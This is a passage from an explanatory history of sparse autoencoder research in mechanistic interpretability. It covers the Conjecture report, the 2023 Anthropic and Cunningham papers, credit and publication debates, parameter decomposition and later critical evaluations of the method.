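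In *Sparse Autoencoder features are bimodal*, Huben then compared the lower group's scores with those of randomly generated dictionaries and found almost the same distribution. Elements in this group therefore matched the larger dictionary no better than random directions would. An element with a close match in one larger dictionary usually had one in another as well, even though each autoencoder started from a different random state.

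More than 90% of the elements in a dictionary of 256 had close matches, compared with fewer than 25% in a dictionary of 4,096. The number of matched elements still rose with dictionary size, so the larger dictionaries contained additional stable directions along with many unstable ones. Averaging the scores hides this split. For example, if a quarter of the elements score 1 and the rest score 0.3, the average is about 0.48, which looks like poor agreement overall. The low averages in the original language model experiment might have concealed a similar split, but the team did not publish the individual scores.

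Given these results, comparing dictionaries was more useful for picking out individual elements than for choosing a dictionary size. The results also fit Huben's objection, since the smallest dictionary agreed best with larger ones even though it left out many stable directions. It was still unclear what the unmatched elements were, but Huben suggested they could be dead units, attempts to fit noise, or real features that the larger dictionary had missed.

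The evidence on undertraining was mixed. With more training, average agreement rose slowly, and the researchers could not tell whether it would ever be complete, but the number of elements with a match above 0.9 grew more noticeably. Each stable direction was spread over about 85 of the 128 neurons, slightly more than a random direction. This was unexpected because some theories of superposition predict that each feature uses only a few neurons, which makes interference easier to filter out.

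Bricken and colleagues also looked for a single measure of success but found none that satisfied them. They tried choosing the dictionary that minimised the total information needed to describe the data, but this measure did not generally track how interpretable or sparse the features were. They relied instead on several indicators, including reconstruction error, how often each unit was active, and their own inspection of the features. Early on, they checked their methods on synthetic data with known features.

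### The cost of extraction

The Conjecture team worried that extracting the features of the largest models might cost more than training the models. An autoencoder with 100,000 elements for a layer of 1,024 neurons has about 205 million weights, more than six times as many as their entire language model, and it covers only one of six layers. They thought the method might never be practical for the most capable models, especially for inspecting a model repeatedly during training.

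Researchers at OpenAI later trained a dictionary of 16 million elements on activations from GPT-4. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's dimensions, but if each activation vector contained 10,000 numbers, the autoencoder would have had about 320 billion weights, as many as a very large language model. However, it trained on only 40 billion tokens, whereas large language models train on trillions, so it probably cost a small fraction of what GPT-4 did. The forecast looks too pessimistic for a single dictionary, but a complete set of features could still be very expensive. It would require dictionaries for many layers, and nobody knows whether 16 million elements are enough for even one layer.

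### Models built without superposition

If extracting features took too much compute, the Conjecture team's fallback was to build models without superposition. Elhage and colleagues had expected this strategy to greatly reduce performance. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic tried it by training models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This eliminated superposition, but many neurons were still polysemantic.

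They explained this with a model that has a single neuron, which is either on or off. Each input contains one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, and each feature determines a different next token. Language models train on cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability they give to the correct token. If the neuron turns on only for A, the model can predict that token with certainty, but otherwise it has to divide its prediction among three. Its average loss is

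¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82.

If the neuron turns on for both A and B, the model always has two candidates left, and its loss is

ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

The polysemantic neuron gives the lower loss even though there is no superposition. Bricken and colleagues argued that language models will therefore generally represent many features ambiguously rather than a few clearly. Autoencoders don't necessarily have this problem, because they train on squared error instead.

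This argument applies to models with sparse activations. In November 2025, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* that they had more success with sparse weights. They trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, so each neuron had only a few connections. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. The researchers also required about three quarters of the activations to be zero.

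To test these models, they chose 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could while keeping its performance above a set level. The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same overall loss. The circuit for closing a string needed only nine connections.

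Gao and colleagues estimate that their models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and they do not expect the method to produce frontier models. Some neurons remained polysemantic, particularly in circuits for harder tasks. Gao and colleagues suggest that wider models might remove this polysemanticity, but also that a little superposition may be advantageous.

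They also tried to interpret an ordinary model by training a sparse one alongside it, with learned "bridges" that translate activations between the two. Each bridge is a kind of sparse autoencoder, with the sparse model's activations as its hidden layer. In one early test, they changed the sparse model's record of which quotation mark had opened a string and translated that change back into the ordinary model, which became much more likely to close the string with the other mark.

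## Influence, credit and later tests on language models

In the autumn of 2023, two groups reported that sparse autoencoders could find interpretable features in language models. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, supervised by Sharkey, studied two openly available models in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023). Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic followed in October, using a smaller model and far more data.

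Both groups kept the core of the Conjecture design: one hidden layer with a ReLU, dictionary elements of length 1, and an L1 penalty added to the squared reconstruction error. Neither divided the penalty by the dictionary size. The table shows the main differences.

| | Conjecture | Cunningham and colleagues | Bricken and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 6 layers, 31 million parameters | Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M | 1 layer |
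| Activations | 1,024 MLP neurons | Mainly the residual stream (512 or 1,024 dimensions) | 512 MLP neurons |
| Activation vectors | About 15 million | 5 to 50 million | 8 billion |
| Dictionary size | Up to about 100,000 | Half to 8 times the number of dimensions | 512 to 131,072 |
| Weights for detecting and rebuilding | Separate | Shared | Separate |

Cunningham and colleagues used the same weights for the encoder and decoder because they expected the direction that detects a feature to be nearly the same as the one that represents it. Bricken and colleagues found that separate weights helped when two dictionary elements pointed in similar directions. The encoder directions could then differ more than the decoder directions, which made the two features easier to tell apart.

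### Features in Pythia

Cunningham and colleagues scored the interpretability of thousands of dictionary elements with an automated procedure from OpenAI. GPT-4 wrote a description of each element based on text fragments that strongly activated it. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the element's activity on ten other fragments, half of them chosen at random. The element's score was the correlation between its predicted and actual activity.

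Cunningham and colleagues compared 150 dictionary elements with 150 directions from each of several alternatives, including the residual stream's own dimensions, random directions and principal component analysis. In early layers the dictionary elements scored far higher. By layer 4 they scored about the same as independent component analysis, an older method for finding directions whose activity is far from a bell curve, and in the final layer they had almost no advantage. Cunningham and colleagues suggested that the scoring method might partly explain this, since features in late layers are often best explained by their effect on the output, which GPT-4 wasn't given.

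The scores were also modest in absolute terms. The first five elements of one dictionary scored between −0.11 and 0.57. Dictionaries with fewer elements than dimensions scored about as well as larger ones, so a high score doesn't show that a model has more features than dimensions.

A second experiment tested whether the model used the features. Given a sentence in which Alice and Bob go to a store and Alice gives a snack to someone, the model should predict "Bob". The researchers ran the same sentence with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob", recorded the strengths of the dictionary elements, and copied some of them into the original run. They needed to change fewer dictionary elements than principal components to shift the prediction by a given amount. This result is better evidence than the descriptions because it depends on how the model uses the directions.

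The dictionaries still lost a good deal of information. When the researchers replaced one layer's activations in Pythia-70M with the autoencoder's reconstruction, perplexity (roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between) rose from 25 to 40. The method also worked less well on MLP layers, the Conjecture team's original target, where many units died. In some dictionaries with twice as many elements as neurons, fewer than half the elements were active enough to score.

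Cunningham and colleagues looked for a bend in the trade-off between sparsity and accuracy that might mark the correct dictionary. They found a smooth curve, which they took as some evidence that no single correct decomposition exists.

### Features in a one-layer model

Anthropic tried several classic dictionary-learning algorithms before choosing the autoencoder, both because it could handle very large datasets and because it was weaker than the alternatives. A stronger algorithm might recover features that the language model itself cannot access, whereas an autoencoder computes in much the same way as an MLP layer.

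Bricken and colleagues examined a few features closely. One responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activated the feature and 98% of those that activated it strongly. No single neuron responded in the same way. Removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. A second model, trained from a different random start, had a feature whose activity correlated with this one's at 0.91.

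These examples were chosen because they were easy to analyse, so one of the researchers also scored a random sample of features and neurons without knowing which was which. The median score was 12 out of 14 for features and 0 for neurons. In an automated test, Claude used descriptions of the features and neurons to judge which tokens each one made more likely. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

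The main dictionary, with 4,096 elements, preserved 79% of the MLP layer's contribution to the model's predictions, as measured by the loss. The largest dictionary preserved 94.5%. Bricken and colleagues warned that the part not preserved might contain a long tail of rare features.

They also found that features split as dictionaries grew. A dictionary of 512 elements had one feature for base64, a way of encoding data as text. A dictionary of 4,096 elements had three, and one of 16,384 had many more. One large dictionary had over a hundred features for the word "the" in different contexts. The Conjecture team had looked for the dictionary size at which every true feature has its own element. If features keep splitting into narrower ones, there may be no such size, or finding it may matter less than the team thought.

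In May 2024, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues extended the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's commercial models, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. Cunningham was a co-author. Two months later Chris Olah, who leads Anthropic's interpretability research, wrote on the company's Transformer Circuits Thread that a year earlier superposition would have been the field's most important open problem. He cited both 2023 papers among the work that had since brought very significant progress.

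### Credit for the method

Cunningham and colleagues wrote that they were building on the Conjecture report, which had motivated their work. The report's influence on Anthropic is harder to establish.

Anthropic was already working on something similar when the report appeared. Tristan Hume, who led an early version of the company's dictionary-learning project, commented under the report that the team had recently been training autoencoders for sparse coding but had not looked at dead units, loss stickiness or comparisons with larger dictionaries. According to the contribution statement in "Towards Monosemanticity", Trenton Bricken first implemented sparse autoencoders at Anthropic and argued for using them. Bricken had also commented on the Conjecture report before publication, and its appendix on noise-removing autoencoders drew on a 2022 paper by Bricken and others. Ideas therefore passed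 in both directions, and the published record doesn't show who started first.

Bricken and colleagues said their autoencoder was similar to Sharkey's and described the interim reports as independent responses to "Toy Models of Superposition". They wrote that Sharkey and colleagues "deserve credit" for focusing on sparse autoencoders while Anthropic was still exploring them as one of several approaches. Huben, a co-author of the Cunningham paper, thought both groups had followed the Conjecture team's lead but did not know how directly the report had inspired Anthropic.

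On the available evidence, the report launched one of the two 2023 projects and may have encouraged the other, but it did not introduce Anthropic to the idea. In a comment after both papers had appeared, Sharkey guessed that the Conjecture report had brought this line of research forward by between 0.1 and 4 months. In the same comment, Sharkey regretted the scaling of the penalty, the weak language model results, and the figure of 100,000 features, which Sharkey felt too many readers had taken seriously despite the warnings around it.

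### The argument over early publication

Conjecture's policy at the time was to publish quick, rough results. In 2023, anonymous critics argued that its standard for publication was too low and that its posts made useful work harder to find. They wanted clearer hypotheses, stated levels of confidence and internal peer review. They also complained that Conjecture often published isolated observations without building on them.

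One defender replied that preliminary findings are easier to criticise and correct early, and that the sparse coding work had led several independent researchers to change direction. The critics agreed that this counted in Conjecture's favour, but said its failures should count too.

Sharkey considered some of the criticism of the policy undue, arguing that the policy was partly vindicated because two teams had been able to use the results in parallel, and that some of its benefits would take longer to see. The Cunningham paper supports this argument well, but Anthropic's paper supports it less because that project was already under way. The report also had some of the faults the critics described, including unreleased code and an error in the penalty that made its experiments harder to interpret. But readers found the error because the report was public, and outsiders did the follow-up work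 that the critics had found lacking.

### The problems Sharkey left open

Sharkey expected sparse autoencoders to remain central to the field for the foreseeable future, but listed four unsolved problems:

- They probably don't find the features that matter most to the network, and the ones they find are probably too narrow.
- They don't show how features interact to produce the model's behaviour.
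- They deal poorly with attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between token positions, when a head does several unrelated things.
- The L1 penalty makes them understate the strength of features.

A LessWrong commenter illustrated the first problem with a thought experiment about a network that draws animals using fifty variables describing their shapes. An autoencoder trained on many of these drawings might learn an element for "giraffe", and a larger one might add "fat giraffe". But the part of the network that draws would use only the fifty variables, not the concept of a giraffe.

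Braun, Sharkey and two colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tackled this problem in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024). They fed the autoencoder's output through the rest of the language model and trained the autoencoder to preserve the model's predicted probabilities for the next token, rather than to copy a layer's activations. This training doesn't reward the autoencoder for learning directions that have no effect on the predictions.

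On GPT2-small, they compared three autoencoders that damaged the model's predictions by similar amounts:

| Training target | Elements active per token | Elements in use | Increase in the model's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The layer's activations | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| The model's predictions | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Predictions and later layers' activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

By this measure, more than half of the active elements in the standard autoencoder were unnecessary. But an autoencoder trained only on predictions can reach the right answer through computations that the original model doesn't use, and it changed the activations in later layers much more than the standard autoencoder did. Training it to match those activations as well largely fixed this. Training took 2 to 3.5 times as long, and the method still understated feature strengths because it used an L1 penalty.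 Other researchers addressed that by replacing the penalty, for example with TopK.

Sharkey and Braun then moved from studying activations to studying weights. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) argued in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* that sparse dictionaries leave large reconstruction errors, have no standard set of units and don't explain why features are arranged as they are. They cited *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a survey that Sharkey co-led, for a fuller list of difficulties.

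Their alternative treats all of a network's weights as one long vector and splits it into a sum of simpler vectors, called parameter components. The components are trained so that the network needs as few of them as possible on any one input. For instance, if a network stores the fact that the sky is blue, removing the component for that fact should not change the network's output on inputs where the fact is irrelevant. The method recovered the known mechanisms in three toy models, including the one from "Toy Models of Superposition".

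However, each component was as large as the whole network, so the method needed too much computation for realistic models. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) explains that the method also estimated each component's importance from gradients, and introduces a successor that uses much smaller pieces and tests their importance by removing random combinations of them.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, took the approach to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Four of the paper's eight authors, including Braun and Sharkey, were at the company Goodfire. The team divided each weight matrix W into pieces of the form

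W ≈ Σ u_c v_cᵀ.

Each piece reads one direction, v_c, from its input and writes one direction, u_c, to its output. For each input, training searches for the most damaging way to remove the supposedly unnecessary pieces. This is a stricter test than removing them all at once, because if two of them cancelled each other out, removing both would do no harm but removing only one would.

This work addresses the interactions between features and the problem with attention heads. The team traced how pieces combine to produce particular predictions, and found that some pieces with specific roles in attention were spread over several heads. They also compared the pieces with the features of transcoders, which are relatives of sparse autoencoders that predict a layer's output from its input. The pieces were about as interpretable as those features and split less as their number grew. The team also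 edited some weights by hand to change how the model predicted emotions.

The model is still tiny by current standards. Bushnaq and colleagues also note that one must first accept that a real network has distinct mechanisms at all. The Conjecture team made a similar assumption, that a network has a definite set of features.

### Tests with known features

In 2024, Huben tested whether a sparse autoencoder would find features already known from other evidence. The test used a transformer that researchers had trained on the moves of Othello games. They had shown that its activations represent the board, so the model comes close to having planted features.

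Each of the 64 squares can be empty or hold either player's piece, which gives 192 possible features. Linear probes, simple classifiers trained with the correct answers, could identify 180 of them from the activations, so the information was present in a simple form. Only 9 of the autoencoder's elements identified a board feature with high accuracy, mostly for squares in the centre and corners.

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues got better results later that year with many more autoencoders, trained on both chess and Othello models. They allowed several narrow elements to identify the state of a square together, whereas Huben had looked for a single element that did so alone. Their autoencoders recovered much more of the board, but still less than linear probes did. Some of the features Huben didn't find may therefore have been split up rather than lost, but someone who didn't already know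 the rules of Othello would have had trouble recombining them.

### Tests with random networks

Another doubt about the high interpretability scores of 2023 was that an autoencoder might pick up structure in the text itself, even if the language model had learned nothing. In 2025, Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained autoencoders on Pythia models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. The automated interpretability scores were similar to those for the trained models.

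Bricken and colleagues had anticipated this objection in 2023, when they shuffled the weights of their one-layer model and trained an autoencoder on the result. Many of its features responded to a single token, such as "span" or "file", and they could make little sense of the others. The two findings are compatible because a feature for a single word is easy to describe and so scores well, even though it only shows that the network received that word. Automated scores on their own are therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has found something the model learned.

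Experiments in which researchers changed a feature and observed the output are less vulnerable. Bricken and colleagues pointed out that their autoencoder had no information about how the rest of the model used the activations, so sensible effects on the output had to come from the model.

In 2026, besides their synthetic experiments, Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders on real language models while keeping parts of the autoencoders, such as the dictionary directions, fixed at random values. These did almost as well as fully trained autoencoders on standard tests of interpretability, classification and editing. An autoencoder can therefore do well on these tests without learning its dictionary from the language model, so even some tests of a feature's effects may be too easy to pass.

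### Tests on practical tasks

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results on a practical use of sparse autoencoders. The team included Lieberum, who had commented on the original report. They tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt absent from the training data. Classifiers that used a few dictionary elements generalised worse than a linear probe on the model's ordinary activations. The team decided to give research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority but to keep them as a tool.

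The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks cited this decision in a wider criticism of the method, which *SAE vs. RepE* quotes. He suggested that some concepts might be spread too widely across a network, or that the network's operations might not rest on a neat set of human concepts.

Defenders replied that the task barely tested the autoencoder's strengths. A probe needs labelled examples of a concept, whereas an autoencoder can suggest concepts nobody thought to label. In a 2025 paper, Peng, Movva and colleagues recommended using autoencoders to discover unknown concepts rather than to act on known ones. Another reply in the discussion of DeepMind's results distinguished between letting a classifier pick dictionary elements automatically and having a person choose them for it, based on their understanding of the elements.

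Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, largely agreed with a commenter who compared sparse autoencoders to clustering and thought they were useful for making partial sense of activations but unlikely to discover the directions a model truly uses. Marks thought many people had valued the method as a step towards a complete and accurate list of a model's features, and were reasonably disappointed by that standard. Elhage and colleagues had set out this safety goal in 2022.

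Researchers also have trouble measuring whether newer autoencoders are better. Chanin (2026) audited SAEBench, the field's standard set of tests, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* Chanin checked how much the scores varied when the same autoencoder was retested with a different random seed, whether they tracked the truth on synthetic data, and whether they could tell earlier stages of training from later ones. Two of the measures did so badly that Chanin advised against using them, and the others were noisier than researchers had assumed.
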